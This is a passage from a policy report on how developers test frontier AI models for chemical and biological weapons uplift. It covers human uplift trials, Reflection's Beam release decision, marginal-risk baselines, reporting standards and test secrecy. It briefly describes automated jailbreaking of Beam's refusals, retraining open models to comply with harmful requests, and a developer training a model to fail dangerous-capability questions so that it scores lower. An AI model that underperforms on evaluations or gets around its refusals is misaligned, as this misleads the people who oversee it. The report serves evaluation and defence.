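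Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) drew a more worrying conclusion from its own work. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a demanding virology procedure with AI as with the internet alone. It also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, work that the UK government said in its announcement "would previously have been out of reach".

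The fivefold result is compatible with Active Site's because it concerns writing a workable protocol, which comes before the laboratory work. It is harder to reconcile with the poor advice that Active Site's participants received, although the two studies may have involved different kinds of problem. The claim that novices can succeed with AI is weaker evidence of uplift because it doesn't include how many would have succeeded without it. In Active Site's trial, five people completed all the core tasks with only the internet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which contains these findings, also says that models outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work, but that comparison does not measure what novices do with the advice.

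Larger trials with current models would help settle the question. Active Site said in early 2026 that it intended to repeat its study as models and users improve. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

### What a trial costs

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, according to Righetti's essay for METR. That is about $12,400 per participant. Righetti gives only the total, not how much was spent on participants' pay, staff, equipment or the laboratory. The Los Alamos researchers say such studies are expensive and take weeks to months, but do not say what theirs cost.

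A team of four worked full-time on Active Site's trial for more than a year. They designed and piloted the tasks, obtained approvals, recruited 153 people who were free for eight weeks, and ran the sessions. The trial generated hundreds of pages of conversations, and a separate team had to determine how often the advice in them was wrong.

An institutional review board, which protects research participants, approved the study and every later amendment. A biosafety committee approved the laboratory work. Participants gave consent and took safety training, and safety officers supervised every session. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security then considered the risks of publishing the results and authorised their release.

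The Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. The Forum is the AI developers' own consortium, and both it and Sentinel Bio had seats on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders gave advice but had no authority over the study's design or conduct. Advance registration and blinded scoring also limited anyone's ability to steer the result. Still, a board that decides whether results are released would be more clearly independent without funders' representatives.

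Righetti argues that money is a smaller obstacle than people assume. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to create and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Benchmarks are cheaper to repeat, but he notes that models now surpass most of them within months. He thinks talented staff are scarcer than money, especially people who can manage complicated operations.

His figures do not include the cost of a trial large enough to detect a doubling. At Active Site's average cost per participant, a trial with 700 people would cost about $8.7 million. The true figure would probably be lower, because some costs do not depend on the number of participants. Finding laboratory space for 700 novices might be harder than funding the trial.

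### Results about last year's models

Righetti counts four new leading models released during the trial's eight weeks. The researchers gave the AI group access to GPT-5 for roughly the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days, too late for either to have much effect on the average participant. They published the results on 18 February 2026, about six months after the final session. The explanation involving wrong advice came almost nine months after that, when the trial's models were well over a year old.

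Developers cannot hold back each new model that long, so Righetti proposes running trials separately from releases, perhaps twice a year at first, with several models in each. Developers would keep using benchmarks for individual releases and use the trials to judge how far to trust those benchmarks. The Los Alamos researchers suggest using large trials to find exactly where AI helps people, then turning those situations into tests that developers could run quickly on new models.

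The first proposal assumes that a developer can correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a model on a company's own servers is more helpful than expected, the company can strengthen its safeguards. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. But the company can't strengthen the safeguards on copies that people have already downloaded. He also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, since good filters take months to develop and early ones often block legitimate science.

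Active Site's result is also of limited use for release decisions because it does not show how much any single model helped. Participants could switch between companies' models whenever they liked, which is realistic. To compare two models reliably, the researchers would need a separate group for each.

### Studying novices or experts

Critics of this kind of trial argue that researchers are studying the wrong people, because experts should benefit from a new model before novices do. A trained biologist knows what to ask, is more likely to notice a wrong answer and can often work out what to try next. If developers wait for novices to succeed before adding safeguards, they may act long after the model has become useful to experts.

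Two past cases lend this argument some support. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters case was a specialist, and Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme had members with scientific training. The reanalysis also fits the argument, because an experienced biologist might have caught some of the errors that misled Active Site's participants. Within the trial, however, people with more biology experience did not benefit significantly more from AI. This result is weak evidence about experts, because it comes from a single task and a group chosen for its lack of experience.

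Supporters of novice trials reply that there are far more novices. Under the central values in Righetti's model, doubling the laboratory success rate of people with doctorates would add 0.12 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, while adding ten percentage points to the success rate of STEM graduates would add about 0.4. But the model's appendix suggests a much lower rate of attempted attacks by STEM graduates, one in a billion a year, which would reduce the second figure to about 0.01. Which group deserves more study therefore depends partly on how many people in each would attempt an attack.

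Experts also have less room to improve at tasks they can already do. A trial that gave them a standard procedure might show no difference, for the same reason that an easy task hid uplift at Los Alamos. Researchers could instead measure how much time AI saves, or set a problem new to the experts. Righetti notes that success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and that such dual-use work needs closer oversight. Experts are also harder to recruit.

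Experts also differ more from one another than novices do. One may have just finished a doctorate while another has 20 years in virology, so chance differences between small groups could obscure the effect of AI. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing each expert's work with and without AI, as Scale AI's study did for some of its novices. But they would have to find two tasks of equal difficulty and account for anything people learned from the model in the first task and used in the second.

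These difficulties don't justify studying only novices. Righetti wants pilot studies of experts to begin now because the methods will take time to get right. Active Site thinks its approach could be extended to doctoral students, specialised biological AI and practical skills in chemistry. The extension to chemistry would fill a particularly large gap, since Active Site and Los Alamos both used only biological tasks.

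## How Reflection assessed its Beam model before release

Developers usually have to decide whether to release a model long before a trial as slow as Active Site's could finish. They rely on benchmarks, expert testing and perhaps a small study of users. This evidence seldom settles whether a model is dangerous, so the decision depends heavily on how the developer responds to uncertainty. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason to add safeguards. In 2026, Reflection found no clear sign that its Beam model added to existing risks and let anyone download it.

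### Safeguards without proof of danger

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not know whether the model had crossed the company's CBRN threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than the previous model on some stand-in tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested. While it kept testing, Anthropic applied stricter protections, including a filter for a narrow range of content about biological weapons.

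Anthropic's policy applies the stricter protections both to a model that reaches the threshold and to one that the company has not yet shown to be far enough below it, as Anthropic explained when it announced the decision. A test that is inconclusive because it is too small or too noisy therefore leads to more protection. Anthropic could remove the protections later if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

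OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a similar decision made two months later on mixed evidence. ChatGPT Agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version trained not to refuse. They thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but they also found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. Despite the lack of definitive evidence, OpenAI activated the safeguards meant for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

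OpenAI's earlier models were already close to the threshold, and it worried that several improvements, each minor alone, could together carry a model across. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such measures. NTI recommended the decision to other developers as good practice.

This kind of caution has fairly small downsides for a company that runs the model on its own servers. An unnecessary filter uses some computing power and blocks some legitimate scientists, but the company can switch it off, which a developer that gives away its model cannot do.

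### Twenty participants and two models

Reflection released Beam's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on 16 October 2026 (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). A more cautious choice would have been to withhold the weights, perhaps by offering Beam only through Reflection's own servers. The full technical report is dated November, so outsiders could study it only after the release.

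Reflection judged Beam by its marginal risk. A "Limited" rating in the *Beam Model Technical Report* means that, relative to comparable open-weight models, the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or materially expand threats. Reflection ran a small trial to help decide whether Beam met this standard for biological weapons.

The 20 participants had no background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and none had studied beyond undergraduate level. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam, and the other ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Everyone had five hours to write a laboratory plan for making one dangerous virus, with only their assigned model for help. Reflection concealed the model's name from them.

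Nemesys Insights, the firm that worked on Amazon's planning study, developed a 14-part rubric with two outside specialists. A plan passed or failed each part, and some parts counted for more than others. These marks made up 80% of the score, and the rest depended on how far the plan got through the sequence of stages. The experts left several key items out of the rubric so that it would not become an information hazard. One expert graded the plans, whereas Amazon's study used at least four experts for each plan.

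| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Highest score | about 4 | 56 |

Kimi K3 appears more helpful on average, but one person earned about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's points. Without that person, the group's average falls to about 1. Only three of the 20 participants scored any points. One group had to include at least two of those three, and if the models were equally helpful, that would be the Kimi K3 group half the time.

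Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small, the result was not statistically significant, and the trial covered only one virus. It also notes that nobody checked the plans in a laboratory and calls the trial one piece of evidence among several.

Even so, Reflection concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors", which is more than the trial can support. No group worked without AI, so Reflection could not measure uplift over using the internet alone. The zeros are somewhat reassuring, because someone who scored zero with a model could not have done worse on this rubric without it. But one person with no scientific background scored 56 after five hours with Kimi K3. Reflection treats this as an outlier and does not explain it, though one novice in ten who gets a lot of help may matter more to an assessment of misuse than the nine who get little.

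### What a trial of this size can detect

A small trial can reveal only a very large effect. Suppose nobody in the comparison group writes a workable plan. With ten people in each group, at least four users of the new model would have to succeed for the difference to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The table gives the true success rate that the new model's users would need for a 90% chance of a significant result.

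| People in each group | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| 10, as in Reflection's trial | about 55% |
| 40, typical of Amazon's planning study | about 19% |
| 77, as in Active Site's laboratory trial | about 10% |

Reflection mainly needed to know whether Beam was more helpful than Kimi K3, and the trial didn't settle that either. One of the ten Beam users scored above zero, compared with two of the ten Kimi K3 users. A 95% confidence interval for the difference, combining the Wilson intervals for the two groups, runs from 42 percentage points lower with Beam to 24 points higher, so the result is compatible with Beam helping novices considerably more often than Kimi K3.

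The trial was still worth running because it would probably have detected a model that enabled most novices to write a good plan, and it took at most 100 hours of participants' time, compared with nearly 4,000 in Amazon's study. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

### The rest of the evidence

Reflection also compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models on biology benchmarks.

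| Benchmark | Beam | Kimi K3 | Expert reference | Beam's rank among 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 59.3% | 33% | 8th |
| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 47.9% | 14% | 8th |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 52% | 50.5% | 21% | Tied for 3rd |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61% | 60% | 31% | 1st |

Beam scored above the expert reference on all four tests. Compared with the other models, it was unexceptional on the first two and near the top on the two most relevant to misuse, though the five best scores on human pathogens were within one percentage point of each other. Beam ranked eleventh on two longer computer-based design tasks.

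The *Beam Model Technical Report* also reports that Beam refused 65% of the high-risk biological requests in one benchmark, second only to a model that refused 77%. Kimi K3 refused at most 36%. The security company Gray Swan then used an automated attacker to try to bypass Beam's refusals, with up to 200 attempts per scenario. The attacker succeeded in fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios.

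These refusals may partly explain why Beam's users scored lower in the human trial, since Beam's virology knowledge was similar to Kimi K3's but it was much more likely to refuse. Reflection does not say how often Beam refused trial participants' requests. The reason for the lower scores matters for an open-weight model because people who download it can retrain it to comply. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a more demanding check, in which the developer retrained its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and then repeated the dangerous-capability tests. The retrained models remained comparable to existing open ones. Reflection does not list such a test among its evidence for Beam's biological rating.

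The evidence on chemical weapons was more limited. Beam answered 62% of 408 multiple-choice questions correctly, within the other models' range of 59% to 78%, and there was no human trial.

Reflection rated Beam "Limited" for both biological and chemical weapons. Besides the test results, it cited practical barriers to misuse and the wide availability of comparable models.

Anthropic's 2025 rule might have led to a different decision. Beam scored about twice as high as the expert reference on human pathogens, and the trial was too small to show that Beam was far below a threshold for helping novices. Under that rule, this uncertainty would have counted against releasing Beam without further protection. Reflection instead counted the lack of a visible increase over Kimi K3 in favour of release.

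### How the baseline can decide the answer

Beam looks ordinary among open models, even though its results look strong compared with those of human experts. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines, including human performance, technology from an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. At least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks as of October 2025 referred in some way to comparisons with competitors.

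Developers do not always make clear which baseline they use to measure marginal risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a world without modern AI, such as one with only 2023 technology, from a world that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds developers' policies inconsistent on this point. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes heightened marginal risk as more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". This description fits either baseline, because existing tools could include recently released models.

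There is a good case for Reflection's choice. If an attacker can already download an equally helpful model, withholding Beam would deprive legitimate users of it and barely slow the attacker. Thinking Machines released Inkling partly for this reason.

Williams and colleagues object that companies often cannot measure a competitor's abilities or safeguards accurately. That is less of a problem here because Reflection could test Kimi K3 directly. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since published that model's weights, so the baseline is also permanent.

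A second model that is only as capable as the first can still add risk if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a project has three steps, and each model gives correct advice on any step half the time, independently. One model gets all three steps right 12.5% of the time. A person who consults both and can recognise correct advice has a 75% chance of getting it at each step and a 42% chance of getting it at all three. The gain would usually be smaller in practice, because real models tend to share some mistakes and novices often cannot recognise correct advice.

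A model can also add risk by being easier to run. Beam has about 501 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the model), compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, so it needs less hardware. Reflection's trial could not measure this effect because everyone received a working model. Thinking Machines considers it important "but not sufficient" to find that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities. It also looked at whether Inkling made those capabilities easier to use.

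A more basic objection is that a comparison with Kimi K3 does not show that Kimi K3 is safe. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax safety measures by arguing that a competitor had caused more deaths.

### Many small steps

A moving baseline can hide a large increase in risk over a series of releases. Suppose that 1% of novices can write a workable plan without AI, and that each new model raises the figure by two percentage points. After ten releases the figure is 21%, but if each developer compared its model only with the last one, each would have reported an increase of just two points. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect.

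Small trials make this problem worse because they cannot detect the individual steps. By the formula used earlier for Active Site's trial, a 90% chance of detecting the first step, from 1% to 3%, would take roughly 840 people in each group, while the same chance of detecting the whole change, from 1% to 21%, would take about 40. Comparing against a fixed baseline therefore reveals accumulated risk and takes far fewer people than detecting each step.

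OpenAI accounted for this problem in its decision on ChatGPT Agent by considering the combined effect of several small improvements. Reflection could have done something similar by adding an internet-only group to its trial. The comparison with Kimi K3 would still have tested what Beam's release changed, and the new group would have provided a fixed baseline for judging later models. With only ten people, though, it would have revealed little except a very large effect.

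## What developers publish about their tests

Outsiders can question Reflection's conclusions about Beam because the company published the size of its trial, the scores and the name of the comparison model. When they release a model, most leading developers publish similar information in a document called a model report, model card or system card. Deciding how much detail to include is difficult.

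### Reasons to publish

A reader who knows how a developer ran a test can judge whether the result supports the developer's conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that model reports often look like scientific papers but omit basic facts about method that such papers need to be credible. It argues that governments need this evidence to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough. This evidence matters most for models that anyone can download.

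Published results also let people compare models. SecureBio's public dashboard covers nine companies' models over more than three years and shows trends that a report on one model cannot.

Publication gives other people a chance to find developers' mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a public change log. Nineteen days after releasing the model, OpenAI announced there that it had set up a health benchmark incorrectly and was replacing the scores.

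Without test results, nobody outside a company can tell whether it has kept its promise to add safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. McCaslin and colleagues cite as warnings Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

### Reasons to hold back

A good test of dangerous knowledge has to include some of that knowledge. Its answer key gives correct solutions to problems most people can't solve, so publishing it could help someone who faces the same problems.

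Attackers could also use published results to choose a model, for example if a developer reported that one was unusually good at a harmful task and had weak safeguards. Even a general finding can draw attention to a dangerous idea, and Scale AI's researchers worried that their own results might do this.

Publishing the questions can also spoil the test, because later models may train on them, and a replacement is expensive.

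These objections apply much more to some details than to others. The answers to a test's questions might help someone make a weapon, but the number of questions would not.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts test details by who should see them. The Forum published the scheme that March after discussions with experts, and it covers only biological tests. Its general rule is to share a detail more widely only when there is high confidence that this will not create a hazard.

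| Who sees it | What they see | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The research question, type of test, participants' backgrounds, models tested, main findings, limitations and an example question with any dangerous parts removed | Other researchers can judge the work and build on it, with little risk of helping an attacker |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | Full descriptions of the feared attack, detailed methods and interpretation, and techniques for improving the model's performance | Experts need these details to criticise and improve the tests, but they could guide an attacker |
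| Almost no one beyond the developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, training data and private test sets | The risk outweighs the benefit even among trusted experts |

A detail can move between tiers. A developer could share a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Test results can also affect what developers disclose. Developers should normally name the models they tested, but the Forum makes an exception if naming a model would reveal a serious weakness and the model is not yet public.

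Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Describing a test that the model failed reveals relatively little sensitive information, and outsiders need the details because the claim may be the main argument for releasing the model. But if a model has crossed a threshold, the developer might publish little more than the overall level of risk.

This makes sense for any single report, but if developers describe their tests fully only when the results are reassuring, a short report becomes a sign that a model is dangerous. Bostrom's warning that clumsy concealment can reveal the value of a secret applies here. A developer could avoid sending this signal by deciding what to publish before it sees the results, though it would still need an exception for serious weaknesses.

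The Forum's experts disagreed about whether developers should publish their elicitation methods, which testers use to get the best performance from a model, for example by improving the prompts or giving it tools. Many favored publishing them, since a low score may only mean that the testers did not try very hard. Because of the disagreement, the Forum left the details out of the public tier, but it suggests that developers could publish general information, such as the number of hours spent on elicitation.

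The scheme also restricts the detailed methods of uplift studies to trusted networks or keeps them private. Practice has since become more open. For example, Active Site published the design of its laboratory trial, its statistical methods and the changes it made along the way.

### The STREAM standard

In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published a standard called STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports"). It sets out what information a reader needs to understand a test, whereas the Forum's tiers set out who may see a detail. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, but not red-teaming or uplift studies.

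The three lead authors each expanded an earlier checklist by Righetti, combined their drafts, and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then tried a near-final version on two real model reports to see whether different readers would give similar grades.

| Category | Number of criteria | What a report should include |
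|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | The danger the test concerns, the scores that would matter and an example question |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of questions, and how the answers were checked and graded |
| Elicitation | 3 | The version of the model, the safeguards in place and the methods used to get its best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, margins of error, the number of runs and results under other conditions |
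| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, expected progress, time allowed for review and any disagreements |

Graders give one point for each criterion that a report satisfies and half a point for each one it partly satisfies. There are 28 criteria, but no single test has to meet more than 23 because some are alternatives. For example, a benchmark may use human graders or an automated one.

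Developers can withhold hazardous details without losing points if they give the details to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. They can also black out part of an example. In one sample answer, McCaslin and colleagues remove the organism and all the procedures but leave the type of task, the approximate length of each missing passage and the question's difficulty relative to the rest of the test. A reader can then see how demanding the question is without learning anything dangerous.

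All the information has to be in the model report itself. A developer gets no credit for a fact that readers must look up in another paper, even if it is public.

STREAM grades only how developers report their tests. A developer could get full marks for an honest account of a bad test, though a good account should at least let readers see that the test was bad. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grade to judge whether a model is safe.

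### What the details add to a score

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test when SecureBio tested it in April 2026. Someone who saw only that score might think the model was mediocre.

GPT-5.5 scored more than twice the expert average of about 22% and beat every expert who took the test, though the experts often answered only some of the questions and had limited time for each.

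The sample size shows how precise the score is. SecureBio used 322 questions, ran the test at least ten times and reported a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points. That margin seems to cover only the variation between runs on the same questions. A different set of 322 questions of the same kind could change the score by more. An approximate upper limit for the 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 322) = 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points.

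The smaller margin helps readers judge whether SecureBio would get a similar score if it repeated the test, while the larger one is a better guide to how well the model would do on virology problems in general.

A model's score may depend on whether it refuses to answer and how long it has to think. SecureBio turned off the filters for biological content, set the model to think for a long time, and recorded no refusals. The score therefore measures what the model knows with its filters off.

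A pass mark shows how a developer would respond to the score. Anthropic treats a score on this test as notable if it at least matches the expert average, and GPT-5.5's score would easily qualify. A pass mark is more convincing if the developer sets it before running the test. It becomes less useful once every leading model exceeds it.

Even with all this information, a reader could not work out how much GPT-5.5 would help a novice or how likely it is to contribute to an attack.

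### How three reports from 2025 scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, chosen from among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published no report on their leading model, or too little about chemical and biological tests to grade.

Two of the three graders usually assessed each test independently, and then all three met to settle disagreements. For Google DeepMind's report, one person did the first grading. The three graders also sent their findings to the companies and considered any objections. All three had helped to write STREAM, so they were applying their own idea of good reporting. The developers could not have followed the standard, because it did not yet exist.

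| | OpenAI's o3 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant criteria at least partly met for a single test | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | At most 11 of 23 | At most 5 of 19 |
| Gave expert scores for the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test | No | No | Yes |

Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one test across the three reports, and another eight were partly met by at least one test. No report met the remaining seven. None of the reports included an example question, an adequate account of elicitation or a statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

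Missing details can change how readers interpret a test result. For example, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. In the version SecureBio recommends, the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI stated which format it had used, but not how this might affect the comparison.

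Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. They acknowledge that the virology comparison is flawed because the experts took a harder version of the test than Gemini did.

The Claude Opus 4 report described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. It included no example question, so readers could not tell whether the test mostly measured memory for facts or the ability to plan.

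### Were the missing details hazardous?

A developer that withholds details "for safety" could be hiding a poor test or an unwelcome result, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. One reply is that most of the details reports leave out are not hazardous. If so, developers could publish most of them and withhold only the hazardous ones.

The criteria support this reply. By a generous count, about seven of the 28 require information that might help an attacker, such as example questions, grading instructions or ways of getting past safeguards. The others require facts such as the number of questions, the graders' qualifications and the time allowed for review.

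The scores support it too. The reporting on Gemini's best-reported test missed at least 14 of the 19 relevant criteria. Seven criteria went unmet in every report, so they can account for at most seven of the 14 gaps. At least half of the gaps therefore concerned information that a developer had published, at least in part, about some test. For the best-reported Claude Opus 4 test, the same calculation gives at least five of 12. This does not prove that every missing detail was safe to publish, because a detail can be safe to publish for one test and dangerous for another. But it is hard to believe that the danger of publishing an expert average or a margin of error depends on the test.

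Hazard better explains why two of the items, example questions and elicitation methods, are missing from every report, but it is not a full explanation. OpenAI had published a partly blacked-out question in its 2024 study of biological threats, so it could have done the same for o3. A brief list of methods was enough for partial credit on elicitation, and the Forum considers some of these methods suitable for the public. Developers could also say what would have changed their conclusions without revealing anything dangerous. Reed and colleagues would also have given credit for sensitive details if an independent party had vouched for them.

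The reply therefore holds up well for these three reports, but they contained only benchmarks that the standard covers. Red-teaming and uplift studies involve more sensitive material, and a larger share of what developers omit when reporting them may be hazardous.

The evidence also doesn't show that developers used safety as a pretext for leaving out information. The missing context would have made both o3 and Gemini look more capable, which is consistent with a pretext. But SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report, so OpenAI was not ignoring established advice. Google DeepMind's omission of expert scores is harder to excuse, because the scores for Gemini's tests were already public when it published its report, though this may have been an oversight. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may also leave out elicitation details to protect commercial secrets.

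A developer can make the suspicion easier to check by stating what kind of detail it has withheld, why, and whether the detail affects the conclusion. SecureBio follows a version of this rule in its own reports, where developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but cannot make it remove an unfavourable result.

### Reports from 2026

Reed and colleagues called for similar studies of later reports, but nobody appears to have published a full STREAM grading of the 2026 reports. Some of those reports contain several details that were missing a year earlier.

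Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives confidence intervals for the virology test and the expert average used as the pass mark. It also identifies which tests used an earlier version of the model without the usual refusals. Anthropic also published the scale its expert red-teamers used and each expert's rating. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero.

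The company also disclosed that it had updated the software for its virology test to work with newer models' settings, then run two older models on both versions.

| | Old version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |

The update reversed the models' order. The differences are small, and Anthropic does not consider them meaningful. But they show why Mythos 5.1's score of 58% is not directly comparable with the 52% that SecureBio reported for GPT-5.5. Part of the six-point gap could come from how each organisation ran the test.

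The pass marks were less informative about Anthropic's decision. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer virology tasks, above the pass mark of 0.80. Anthropic concluded that the model might be able to help people with basic training make known weapons. Anthropic was already treating earlier, generally less capable models as if they could do this, so a score of 0.79 would probably have led to the same safeguards.

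Anthropic refers readers to earlier system cards for detailed descriptions of these tests. This saves space, but Anthropic would get no credit under STREAM for details that appear only in those cards.

Outside reviewers could criticize Anthropic's assessment in detail because the card described more than the result. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, they agreed that the model probably could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon, but objected that this conclusion relied on a small number of experts, only three of whom had assessed chemical weapons. They also noticed that in one biological design task, people could work for two to three hours, while the model had an allowance of one million tokens (the units of text it processes), worth about $50. At the reviewers' estimate of $150 to $250 an hour, the people's time was worth $300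 to $750, or six to 15 times as much. The reviewers put the gap at two to ten times, perhaps because the model also had other computing resources. By either estimate, a larger allowance might have raised the model's score.

Anthropic has also become more open about its doubts. When it released Claude Mythos 5 earlier in the year, it decided that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

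OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card replaces a single score with a curve showing how performance changes with the amount of thinking the model does. This helps with the elicitation problem, because readers can see whether the score was still rising when the test ended. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable, since its tests and grading methods change. Anyone who charts progress by copying scores from successive cards could therefore mistake a change in the test for a change in the models.

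Outside evaluators can add some of the missing context. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a virology score of about 54% and states that the model worked without Codex, OpenAI's software for letting models use tools. It also lists the versions SecureBio tested and refers readers to a full technical report.

### Keeping the questions secret

The details of a test can be public even if its questions are not. SecureBio has published the rules it follows to keep its tests useful from one model to the next. For private tests, it does not give developers the solutions or other scoring information. It also reports only summary statistics, so a developer might learn that its model scored 54% but not which questions the model got wrong. Developers may not train their models on any part of the tests.

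These rules guard against both inflated and artificially low scores. A developer may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. If it knew the questions, it could train the model to refuse or fail those in particular, which would lower the score without making the model any safer.

SecureBio also marks its files with canary strings, which are sequences of characters that should not appear anywhere else. If a string turns up on a public website, the file has probably leaked. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. The method fails if someone copies a question without the string, so SecureBio separately checks whether its tasks have become public.

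As a further check, the organisation keeps a second set of questions that it never shares with outsiders, and it regularly tests models on both sets. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on equally difficult secret ones, it may have seen the shared ones in training. If it does much worse on the shared questions, the developer may have trained it to fail them.

A small set of secret questions can reveal only large differences between a model's scores on secret and shared questions. Suppose a test has 200 shared questions and 50 secret ones, and a model's true success rate is 50% on both. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than 15 percentage points about one time in 20. If a developer had raised or lowered the model's score by ten points by training it on the shared questions, the change could easily go unnoticed. A larger secret set would make the check more sensitive,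 but each question in it costs money to write, and outside researchers cannot inspect it.

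## Who sees the results that are not published

Outsiders cannot judge secret test questions, redacted parts of model reports, or methods left out of scientific papers. One solution is to let a limited group see this material. Such arrangements differ in who gets access, who makes the decisions, what they can remove from the public version, and whether anyone independent can check the removals.

### Two scientific papers

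Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, warned that software for finding medicines could also propose highly toxic compounds. They described their work in general terms but withheld the compounds and other technical details. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the project began as a thought experiment and turned into a computational proof. The proof made the warning more convincing but left the researchers with dangerous results to protect.

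The four researchers decided for themselves what to withhold. Two of them worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, the company whose software they used, so they knew the material well, but no independent body controlled access to it. The journal thanked two peer reviewers without saying whether they had seen the withheld details. A sceptical reader could trust the researchers, ask them for more details or repeat the work, though a paper warning about misuse should not encourage readers to repeat it.

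*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) reported a weakness in the software that DNA companies use to screen orders and an update that reduced it. The companies received the update before the paper came out, much as security researchers let a software maker fix a flaw before announcing it. The fix was imperfect, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, so full publication would still have carried some risk.

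The researchers therefore placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva that manages access to them. Applicants explain who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and IBBIS's reviewers decide whether to grant access. The material has several tiers based on hazard, and approved users sign an agreement on how they may use it. IBBIS can release material more widely if it stops being hazardous, and another body can take over if IBBIS closes.

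This clearly improves on the 2022 arrangement, because critics can apply to someone other than the people whose work they are questioning. But IBBIS has to judge applicants partly by their affiliation and stated purpose, which were poor guides to intent in Anthropic's five cases. An honest researcher at a little-known institution may find it harder to get access than a dishonest one at a famous university.

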